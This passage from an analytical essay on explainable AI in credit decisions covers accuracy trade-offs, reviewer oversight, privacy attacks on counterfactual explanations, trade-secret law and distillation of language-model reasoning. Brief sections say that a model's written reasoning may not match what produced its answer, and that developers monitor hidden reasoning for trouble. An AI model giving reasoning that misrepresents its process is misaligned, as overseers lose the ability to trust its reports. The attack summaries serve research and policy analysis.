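| Students: correct among the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Houses: correct among the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The opaque and interpretable models were almost equally accurate overall. But assessors visit only the houses at the top of the list, and the opaque model was clearly better at choosing those. Of every 1,000 houses they visited, about 850 would meet the threshold with the opaque model and 780 with the interpretable one. Whether the trade-off appears can therefore depend on how people measure accuracy.

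Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each saw one opaque and one interpretable model, tried to predict its output for a given student or house, and tried to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. On average, people did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree tended to pick the feature at its root as the most important, even when it wasn't.

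This is a useful warning against assuming that people understand a model because its structure is simple, but it is weaker evidence that opaque models are just as intelligible. Everyone, including those who saw the opaque models, first received a summary of how much each feature mattered. The survey took most people about ten minutes, and some misunderstood the second task. Neither task tested what the refused applicant needs, which is to find a mistake in her own case or learn what to change.

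### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated a new generation of *generalised additive models*. Such a model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_K(x_K)$$

The bank could print the curve for debt payments and show the applicant where she falls on it. A scoring table is a crude version of this kind of model, in which each curve has a single step. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of this evaluation as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

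Benchmark rankings are less favourable to explainable models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran 16 models on 51 carefully chosen tabular data sets. The models included the Explainable Boosting Machine, one of the best-known additive models, but opaque models took the top four places. The best results came from combining several kinds of model, which makes a system even harder to follow. Newer opaque models have since moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a large network, trained in advance on other tables, that beat every other model on this benchmark. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the network's successor won about 80 per cent of its comparisons with AutoGluon, a system that combines many models.

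TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, which depend on how often one model beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. TabPFN-3 is rated 72 points above its predecessor, which corresponds to winning about six comparisons in ten. But a rating doesn't show how large the wins were, which matters much more to the applicant than the ranking. A model that was right about one more applicant in every thousand, on every data set, would win every comparison. The findings of Kruschel and colleagues are therefore consistent with the leaderboards if opaque models usually win by a little.

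Researchers have also begun to make parts of the new networks interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of such a network with a weighted average of past outcomes:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

With this method the bank could show which past borrowers counted most towards the 23 per cent. On 55 data sets the method was right 82.88 per cent of the time, making roughly 20 more errors per 10,000 cases than a comparable opaque network. But a neural network still determines which borrowers resemble the applicant, and nobody can follow that step. *XNNTab* (2025) instead presents a neural network built to be interpretable, which matched opaque models on some data sets and was slightly less accurate on others.

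Billa and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of interpretable methods, testing 16 of them on 216 data sets. They didn't include opaque models, so they couldn't measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but their results suggest one reason people may overestimate it. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a data set didn't reliably predict which would do best. A bank that finds one scoring table less accurate than its 800 trees therefore hasn't shown that interpretability reduces accuracy, because a different interpretable model might have done better.

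Trying several models takes work. Billa and colleagues found that methods which search for very compact models take much longer to train. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) notes that many practitioners choose opaque models partly because they seem easier to use off the shelf. Some of what people call a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore a trade-off between effort and interpretability, and saving effort is a much weaker reason than accuracy to leave the applicant without an explanation.

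### Does readable reasoning cost a language model anything?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that an early version of its R1 model, released in January 2025, mixed several languages in this reasoning. The company trained R1 itself with an added reward for keeping to one language, and reported that this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

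In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to carry strings of numbers from one step to the next instead of words, which left no reasoning for a person to read. The model did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required planning ahead, but worse on school mathematics problems. Both results come from models much weaker than those of late 2026, and neither shows how much accuracy readable reasoning would sacrifice now. A readable chain of reasoning may also fail to match what produced the answer, so a developer could give up accuracy and still not have a faithful explanation.

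### What if people check the decisions?

The model's errors become the bank's errors only if nobody corrects them. An interpretable model that makes more errors might still lead to better decisions if reviewers could spot them more easily. Suppose that over 10,000 applications an opaque model makes 500 errors and an interpretable one makes 700. Reviewers catch none of the opaque model's errors and a share $c$ of the interpretable model's, and they never overrule a correct output. The interpretable model then comes out ahead if

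$$700(1 - c) < 500, \quad \text{that is, if } c > \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

Neither assumption is realistic. A reviewer who reads the applicant's file may notice a stranger's debt without knowing how the model works, so reviewers will catch some share $d$ of the opaque model's errors too. They will also sometimes overrule an output that was correct. If they do this to a share $f_I$ of the interpretable model's correct outputs and $f_O$ of the opaque model's, the condition becomes

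$$700(1 - c) + 9{,}300 f_I < 500(1 - d) + 9{,}500 f_O$$

The share of errors that reviewers must catch changes quickly:

| Opaque model's errors caught | Opaque model's correct outputs overruled | Interpretable model's correct outputs overruled | Interpretable model's errors they must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | more than 29% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | more than 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 1% | more than 42% |
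| 10% | 0% | 1% | more than 49% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | more than 35% |
| 0% | 0% | 5% | more than 95% |

Needless interventions do so much damage because correct outputs greatly outnumber errors. Overruling just 1 per cent of the interpretable model's correct outputs adds 93 errors. If reviewers accepted all of the opaque model's outputs but overruled more than about 5.4 per cent of the interpretable model's correct ones, the interpretable model would still end up with more errors, even if reviewers corrected every error it made.

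The evidence on reviewers isn't encouraging. Grote and Buchholz describe an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people understood a simple model's predictions better than an opaque one's, but made no better decisions with it and failed to correct its mistakes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites research in which reviewers deferred to recommendations they should have checked, or made decisions less accurate by intervening. Grote and Buchholz warn against reading too much into such laboratory studies, because the participants are rarely experts, have little incentive to do well, and are using the model for the first time.

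Experienced loan officers might do better, and the bank could test this by slipping files with known mistakes into their work. The applicant can also catch mistakes, because she knows her own debts better than any loan officer does. She would notice at once if a letter mentioned a loan she never took out. But a faithful post hoc explanation of the 800 trees could let her catch the same mistake, which would raise $d$ as well as $c$.

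### What people prefer

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put the choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, broadly representative of England, who spent five days hearing experts and discussing four uses of AI. They could choose a system that was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, one that matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, or one that beat the expert and explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

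| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job candidates | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came out. But a rejected job candidate could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted that there was always one best person for a job. In the criminal justice scenario, some doubted that a machine could judge whether someone would reoffend at all. The refused loan resembles the job application, though it was not among the scenarios, because the applicant can act on the explanation.

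The votes on the medical and the other scenarios may have differed partly because the juries heard different witnesses. A patient waiting for a kidney spoke about transplants, whereas the witnesses on recruitment worked for agencies that would use the system. The organisers also built the trade-off into the options, so no juror could choose a system that was both accurate and explained.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When they asked how important it was that people could understand an AI system, most answers were above the midpoint of the scale, even for systems that were 90 per cent accurate. When people had to give up either interpretability or accuracy, they leaned towards keeping accuracy, and slightly more so when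 the stakes were high. This is nearly the reverse of Rudin's advice to insist on interpretable models where the stakes are highest.

The preference for accuracy was modest. In the largest of these studies, with 1,344 people, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral. People answered on a slider that ran from "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to the opposite, and hardly anyone would want a system that is fully explainable but never right. The juries also suggest that people don't always favour accuracy when the stakes are high, since a court case can matter as much as a kidney transplant.

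Wang and colleagues avoided building in a trade-off. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems, and varied each feature independently:

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A human is involved in the decision | 27.2 points |
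| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |

Respondents therefore valued an explanation a little under half as much as a large cut in errors. They valued it about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants, which suggests that people don't want explanations only as a way to catch mistakes. But the choices were hypothetical, and the explanation had no drawbacks and was "meaningful" by definition.

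None of these studies tested whether people would give up an explanation for 20 fewer errors in 10,000 cases, which may be the kind of choice a bank faces. But their results are evidence against a single rule for every use of AI, and van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policy should differ between fields.

### A moral conflict or an epistemic one?

Many philosophers think that only moral judgement can settle how much accuracy to give up for explainability. They draw on the argument from *inductive risk*, according to which how much evidence we should require before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A wrong diagnosis and an unexplained one do different kinds of harm, so anyone who chooses a model has to weigh them.

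Grote and Buchholz disagree, arguing that in a well-specified task people can often decide by asking only what would give them more true beliefs. Sometimes they can have both accuracy and interpretability, as with Rudin's three rules, and sometimes one clearly matters more. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is opaque, but biologists treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them in the laboratory. They don't need a moral principle to decide that, for now, accurate predictions matter more to them than a model they can follow.

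There are also hybrids, such as the network Alina Barnett and colleagues built for breast X-rays. It compares parts of a new image with typical examples it has learned, and shows the doctor which parts it used. Its accuracy came close to the best available. Grote and Buchholz admit that such hybrids change what "interpretable" means, since the network isn't simple and the doctor follows its comparisons rather than its calculations.

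Their argument works well for proteins, where everyone wants the same thing, but less well for loans, where even counting errors involves a moral choice. Suppose the opaque model's 500 errors are 400 wrongful refusals and 100 bad loans, while the interpretable model's 700 are 300 wrongful refusals and 400 bad loans. Applicants would do better with the interpretable model and the bank with the opaque one. More data would make these figures more precise, but people would still have to decide whose losses should count for more.

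Grote and Buchholz also treat interpretability as a means to knowledge, for example because it helps people find a model's biases. This reason applies to the reviewers, who want to know which outputs are wrong. The applicant may have a claim to the bank's reasons even if knowing them doesn't improve anyone's predictions, because she has to live with the decision and plan around it.

So the bank should settle the factual part first. It can test a scoring table, then additive models, then its 800 trees on loans it has set aside, and measure how much accuracy each step adds. If the last step prevents 20 errors in 10,000, the gain is a poor reason to use a model that nobody can follow. If it prevents 200, and some of those are wrongful refusals, the bank would turn away more people who would have repaid by choosing the simpler model, so that everyone it refused could learn why. Measuring accuracy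 can't settle whether that would be fair to them.

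## What can an explanation give away?

An explanation can do harm even if the bank loses no accuracy by providing it, because the applicant and anyone she shows it to can use it for other purposes. Her letter might reveal facts about earlier borrowers, help a competitor copy the model, or show later applicants how to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

### A neighbour's finances in the letter

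The bank's model learned from past loans, and some methods of explaining it reuse those records directly. To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software may look for a real customer who resembles the applicant but whom the model would accept, and present that customer's details as the example to follow. Developers like this approach because an invented example can be absurd, such as a 25-year-old with twenty years in the same job. Suppose the bank's records include these customers:

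| | Age | Village | Job | Monthly income | Monthly debt payments | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 34 | Aldersee | Nurse | €3,000 | €1,150 | 23% |
| Customer A | 36 | Aldersee | Vet | €3,400 | €950 | 11% |
| Customer B | 52 | Brennfeld | Teacher | €4,300 | €600 | 6% |
| Customer C | 29 | Aldersee | Cook | €2,100 | €900 | 27% |

Among the customers with a risk below 15 per cent, Customer A is the closest match to the applicant. The letter therefore tells the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been a 36-year-old vet in Aldersee who earned €3,400 a month and paid €950 towards debts. If Aldersee has only one vet, the applicant now knows her neighbour's income and debt payments, even if she wasn't trying to find them out. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) calls this an explanation linkage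 attack.

How often this happens depends on the method. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on data about 10,000 people with home-equity credit. Counterfactuals from a method that picks its examples from the training data matched an average of 0.81 real records each. A method called NICE also starts from the nearest acceptable record, but it copies that record's values into the applicant's file one at a time and stops as soon as the decision changes. It produced almost no exact matches on this data. For the applicant, NICE might change only her debt payments, from €1,150 to €950. The letter would still contain a figure from the vet's file, but nobody could connect it with the vet.

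On criminal justice data with only eight facts about each person, NICE's counterfactuals matched about three real records each. Several matches reveal less than one would, because a description that fits three people doesn't show which of them it came from.

Goethals and colleagues' remedy uses the same idea. In a *k-anonymous* explanation, every description fits at least *k* people in the data. The bank might replace the vet with "a health worker aged 30 to 40 in your district who pays between €700 and €1,050 a month towards debts". This protects the vet but makes the advice less reliable. If the model would accept the applicant only with payments below €1,000, a seventh of that range is wrong for her. Goethals and colleagues introduced a measure of this problem, which they call pureness, and found that grouping only the explanations, rather than the whole data set, preserves more of their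 quality. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that, even with groups of just two, grouping usually protected sensitive facts better but left far fewer counterfactuals valid. Grouping also fails if everyone in a group shares the sensitive fact. If all the health workers in the group had missed a payment, a letter that mentioned it would expose the vet too.

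The bank could avoid showing anyone else's details by altering the applicant's own details until the decision changes. It would then need another way to exclude absurd suggestions, such as keeping a list of facts that nobody can change. But even explanations that contain no real records can reveal something about the training data.

### Finding out who was in the data

An outsider may try to work out whether a particular person was in the training data, which researchers call *membership inference*. The answer reveals little if nearly everyone in Aldersee borrows from the bank, but it would matter a great deal if the bank had trained the model only on customers in debt counselling. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) add in *Explanations Leak* that such leaks make the model itself more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR.

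Explanations can help reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, because models often make more confident predictions about records they learned from. More has to change before the decision on such a record flips, so a large gap between a person's details and the counterfactual suggests that the person was in the data. In 2021 Reza Shokri and colleagues demonstrated a related leak in explanations that show how much each input mattered. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack was right up to 60 per cent of the time, but failed against explanations produced by varying a person's details and rerunning the model. The bank might explain its 800 trees this way.

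Müssener and colleagues attacked seven explanation methods, using data on heart disease and incomes. Their models had learned from half of the records, so guessing whether a record was in the training data would be right half the time. One method explains a prediction by showing the most similar past cases. If someone submits the vet's details and gets them back as the closest case, the vet was in the data, so this attack was right every time. A model that shows which past borrowers counted most towards a score would have the same weakness if the bank let the applicant see those borrowers' records. Attacks on counterfactuals taken from real records were right more than 60 per cent of the time in every test.

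Müssener and colleagues conclude that all seven methods are vulnerable. However, they deliberately chose methods whose output contains raw values from the training data, and one attack did little or no better than guessing on four of the six versions of the data. Their attack on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, was very accurate, but it used a chart with a point for every training record, and a bank has no reason to send an applicant such a chart.

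Babaei and colleagues gave the attacker less to work with. They imagined someone who cannot query the model but has collected counterfactuals that it gave to many different people, as might happen if refused applicants posted their letters online. The attacker also has a sample of similar people who were not in the training data. These are the chances that the attack ranked a random person from the training data above a random outsider, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing:

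| Data | People in the data set | Result, depending on the explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 6,172 | 60–69% |
| Home-equity credit | 10,000 | 49–53% |
| Income, older census | 48,842 | about 51% |
| Income, newer census data | 199,665 | about 51% |

The attack worked on average only for the smallest data set, where a model is more likely to memorise individual records. The highest figure, 69 per cent, came from a method that returned no real records, so inventing the examples does not guarantee privacy. Averages can also hide a few exposed people. On the credit data, when Babaei and colleagues set the attack to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of people outside the training data, it correctly identified 4.7 per cent of those in it when the counterfactuals were real records. A large bank that sends each applicant one invented example probably runs a small risk, but a clinic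 with a few hundred patients should be more careful.

### What noise does to the explanation

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

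Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the bank would have been nearly as likely to get the same model without the vet's record, so the model reveals little about her. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that she was in the data. Ignoring $\delta$, the outsider could become at most 73 per cent sure from the model if $\varepsilon$ is 1, but nearly certain if $\varepsilon$ is 10. For neural networks, engineers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

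The guarantee extends to anything that people later calculate from the model alone. As *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) points out, explanations of a differentially private model therefore inherit its protection. Ezzeddine and colleagues tested the defence on a network that predicts from brainwaves whether someone's eyes are open:

| | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
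|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions correct | 96% | 90% | 88% | 87% | 82% |
| Attack correct, without counterfactuals | 58% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 26% |
| Attack correct, with counterfactuals | 77% | 68% | 74% | 79% | 43% |

The strongest protection reduced the model's accuracy by 14 points. Counterfactuals helped the attacker at every level of noise, and at an $\varepsilon$ of 3 the attack did slightly better than it had with no noise. One reason may be that the counterfactuals came from NICE, which uses real records to build explanations, so the model's privacy guarantee did not cover them. A bank that wants the full protection has to explain the model without consulting its loan files again. The lowest figures for the attack's accuracy are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker who is wrong about a yes-or-no question 74 per cent of the time can be right just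 as often by reversing every answer.

Ezzeddine and colleagues measured the quality of the counterfactuals by the size of the suggested changes and the number of facts they involved, and found that the noise hardly affected it. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites experiments in which this kind of training severely reduced the fidelity of explanations across many types of model and data. Both findings can be true, because a suggested change can be small without reflecting what usually drives the model's output.

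The bank could add noise to the explanation instead of the model. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) reports that following counterfactuals on housing data raised the predicted probability of the desired result by 0.488 without noise, but by only 0.055 with heavy noise. An applicant who relied on a noisy explanation might pay off a loan and be refused again. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* also warns that, because the noise is random, she would get two different explanations if she asked twice about the same decision.

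### The €10 phone contract

A company may care more about its own secrets than about its customers'. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) recognised a right to an explanation.

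The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give a proper explanation. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already disclosed. It lost in October 2019, but CK still got no further information, because the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

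CK then challenged the city's decision. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This raised a second conflict, because CK might need data about other people to find out whether her explanation was true.

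The CJEU ruled that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that was concise and easy to understand. She had to be able to tell which of her data the agency had used. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would help her understand or contest the decision. The agency could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, might be enough. The agency also had to explain how its "equal weighting" had produced a good score when the assessment behind the refusal was bad.

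The CJEU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the CJEU held that a country may not fix the result in advance. The provision is still on the statute book, according to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, but Austrian courts and authorities may no longer apply it.

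The phone operator issued the refusal, but the agency had the duty to explain it. The same court had held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. So if a bank refused the applicant mainly because of a credit bureau's score, she could ask the bureau for an explanation.

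CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a law firm's note on the judgment, warns that nobody yet knows how much companies will have to hand over or how authorities will keep it safe. The GDPR binds the authorities' staff to secrecy, even after they leave, and EU law lets courts restrict who sees secret documents. But a regulator with thousands of complaints may struggle to examine each formula. Disputes have also continued. CMS reports that on the day of the judgment, the campaign group NOYB filed a complaint against a Swedish bank that had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain how it calculated a mortgage rate.

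### How much of the formula does a letter reveal?

The judgment seems to offer a compromise: the applicant learns what would have changed her result, and the company keeps its formula. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how much weight an agency gives to each fact. If the formula is simple, though, they can work out much of the weighting themselves.

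Suppose the bank uses a linear model, with a weight $w_k$ for each characteristic $k$, and accepts anyone who reaches a pass mark. If she misses it by $g$ points, the smallest change in characteristic $k$ that would get her the loan is

$$\Delta_k = \frac{g}{w_k}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{w_j}{w_k} = \frac{\Delta_k}{\Delta_j}$$

If the letter says she needed either €200 less in monthly debt payments or €600 more in monthly income, a euro of debt payments counts three times as much as a euro of income. With one such statement about each characteristic, a competitor would know all the relative weights. The explanation the CJEU suggested would then disclose most of what the company wanted to hide.

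A letter reveals much less about a model with 800 trees, because the effect of each fact depends on the others. A competitor would have to collect many explanations and train a copy on them. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) cites two studies showing that this can work. In 2019 Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that someone could quickly reconstruct a model from explanations based on its gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each input. In 2020 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues used counterfactuals to make highly accurate copies.

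Both attacks work only if the attacker can keep querying the model. A company that sells predictions online answers anyone who pays, whereas the bank explains its decisions only to people who have applied for a loan, and it would notice if one of them applied 5,000 times. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* found that adding a little noise made copying only slightly harder, while the larger amounts that gave real protection also made the counterfactuals poor. The bank therefore has a strong case for not publishing its model, but a weak one for refusing to send a rejected applicant a single letter of explanation.

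### A prison sentence and a secret score

American courts have accepted more secrecy when much more was at stake. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge, who had a report rating Loomis a high risk, sentenced him to six years in prison. The report came from COMPAS, the program that Rudin proposed replacing with three rules. The company behind COMPAS treated how it weighed its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not challenge the score's scientific validity.

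In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check the facts in the report against his own record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Judges could keep using COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the report carried written warnings. One required warning is that the company's secrecy prevents anyone from learning how COMPAS weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

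This solution is weak because a warning gives nobody the means to discover a mistake. Loomis could check whether the report had his age right, but not whether the program gave it too much weight, and the judges did not know either. Under the European approach, the company would have had to show its method to somebody who could decide what Loomis might see.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Wisconsin, because Loomis relied on a general constitutional right, while CK had a statute that entitled her to information. The European procedure is also slow. More than five years after CK first won, the CJEU left an Austrian court to determine what she would receive.

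### Why AI companies hide their models' reasoning

Developers of large language models have far more reason than the bank to fear copying, because customers can send their models millions of questions. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. It works particularly well with written reasoning, which contains the steps towards an answer as well as the answer. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 model on competition mathematics. They started with a capable model, so the examples may mainly have brought out abilities it already had.

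OpenAI had anticipated the problem when it released o1 in September 2024. It hid the model's reasoning, showed users a summary, and listed competitive advantage among its motives. It also wanted to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of trouble, and thought this would be harder if it had to train the model to make that reasoning fit for customers to read. In May 2025 Google replaced the full reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries, and Anthropic began to summarise the longer reasoning of its Claude models.

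Copying has since become a diplomatic dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. It said that one of them, DeepSeek, had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step. The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

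Anthropic's accusation suggests that hiding a model's original reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, since a customer can ask for a new account of the steps. It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several.

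Hiding a model's reasoning can also disadvantage honest customers. Suppose the bank's mortgage chatbot runs on such a model, and a borrower complains about its advice. The bank can give an inspector the question, the answer and the summary of the reasoning, but it never had the full reasoning. Under an arrangement like Europe's for trade secrets, the developer could show the full reasoning to a regulator in confidence. But the developer would need to have kept it, and the bank would need a contract or law that obliged the developer to cooperate.

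### Raising the score without becoming a safer borrower

The bank's remaining worry is that applicants will use its explanations to game the model. Suppose that half of its 1,000 applicants have a savings account, and that 6 per cent of them would default, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The scoring table therefore gives 15 points for having an account. Then a consumer website reveals the rule, and everyone else opens an account with €1 in it. Now all the applicants have an account and 10 per cent of them would default, so the points no longer distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. If the bank keeps awarding the points, it will make more bad loans, and if it drops them, careful savers lose a way to show that they are a good risk. On this argument, secrecy keeps the bank's decisions accurate, which benefits honest applicants.

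This happened in Colombia, which decided who could receive certain welfare benefits by giving households a poverty score, with a fixed limit for eligibility. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) studied scores from before and after local officials learned the formula. Afterwards, suspiciously many households scored just on the eligible side of the limit, and the pattern was stronger where elections for mayor were more competitive. The officials who collected the data apparently did much of the gaming, and they had the whole formula, which is far more than a refused applicant would learn from a letter.

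Many responses to an explanation are real improvements, though. If the applicant pays off a loan because the letter mentioned her debts, the bank gains too. The same row of a scoring table can often be satisfied in either way:

| What the table rewards | A real improvement | A way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment in two years | Paying on time from now on | Hard to find, since the past is fixed |
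| Debt payments below a third of income | Paying off a loan | Moving the loan into a husband's name |
| Two years or more in the same job | Keeping a steady job | Giving a false starting date |
| Savings account with the bank | Saving every month | Opening an account with €1 |

The bank can safely disclose the first row. It can check the second and third against other records, and it can rewrite the fourth to require a year of regular saving, which is hard to fake and may also help people cope with an unexpected bill. In a field experiment in Kenya, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight estimated how hard different kinds of behaviour were to manipulate and used those estimates to design their decision rules. When people knew the rules, these rules performed better than those from ordinary machine learning.

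FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, tells the public roughly how much each type of information counts, with payment history at 35 per cent and amounts owed at 30. Some people still gamed the score by paying to become authorised users on strangers' credit cards, so that the strangers' good records would appear in their own files. In 2007 FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorised users altogether. It later decided to keep counting them but filter out the abuse, because many were cardholders' spouses with a legitimate interest in the shared record. FICO keeps its exact formula secret, so its experience supports disclosing the main factors but not the full formula.

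Secrecy can even reduce accuracy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, shows this by modelling people who can't see a rule and try to infer it from what happened to others. They may guess wrongly and make changes the institution didn't expect, so under some conditions the institution makes more errors than if it had published the rule. Secrecy also favours applicants with connections, such as one who hears about the savings account from a brother who works at the bank.

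The reply about improvements has its own difficulty, because the bank's past loans don't show which changes are improvements. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020) proved that designing a rule that encourages real improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. Vredenburgh's proposal to tell applicants what generally causes repayment therefore requires knowledge that many lenders don't have.

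The weight the bank's worry deserves also depends on who reads the explanation. Nothing a thief changes in response to a fraud model would count as an improvement, but a refused borrower mostly has honest uses for a letter about her debts. The bank could stop rewarding applicants for having a savings account, since that loses its predictive value once people know about it, but its predictions would become somewhat less accurate. Young applicants who do save and have little else in their files to recommend them would lose the most.

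## Do explanations tell people the truth about a decision?

An applicant who plans around the bank's letter needs it to be true. A complete account of her score would be true but useless to her. If the model makes five comparisons in each of its 800 trees, it takes 4,000 steps to reach her score of 23 per cent, such as checking whether her monthly income is above €2,850. Any letter she can follow must leave out nearly all of these steps. Intelligibility therefore conflicts with honesty, because the bank decides what to leave out and she can't see what is missing. The letter may be wrong about the model, or it may mislead her even if every statement in it is true.

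### Testing a letter against the model

Suppose the letter blames her debt payments. An inspector can test this by rerunning the model with different debts, but must also change other details, one at a time, to find out what the letter left out. The results might look like this:

| Change to her file | New risk | What it shows about the letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | |
| Debt payments fall from €1,150 to €950 | 14% | The debts mattered, as the letter says |
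| Credit history lengthens by five years | 23% | The letter was right not to mention it |
| Address moves to another district | 12% | The letter left out something at least as important |

Suppose a letter tells an applicant that her debts decided the outcome. An inspector who tested the system by changing only her debts would judge the letter faithful, even if other details also affected the decision. Nobody can test every combination of details, because 30 yes-or-no details have about a billion combinations.

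Explanation methods also disagree about what mattered. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, compare four methods on a single prediction that a patient had diabetes. One method ranked a measure of family history highest, while another ranked blood sugar highest. The patient's body mass index counted towards diabetes according to two methods and against it according to a third. Each method defines importance differently, so they can give different answers for the same model. A bank that used all four to explain a decision could send the customer whichever explanation it preferred.

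### What language models leave out of their reasoning

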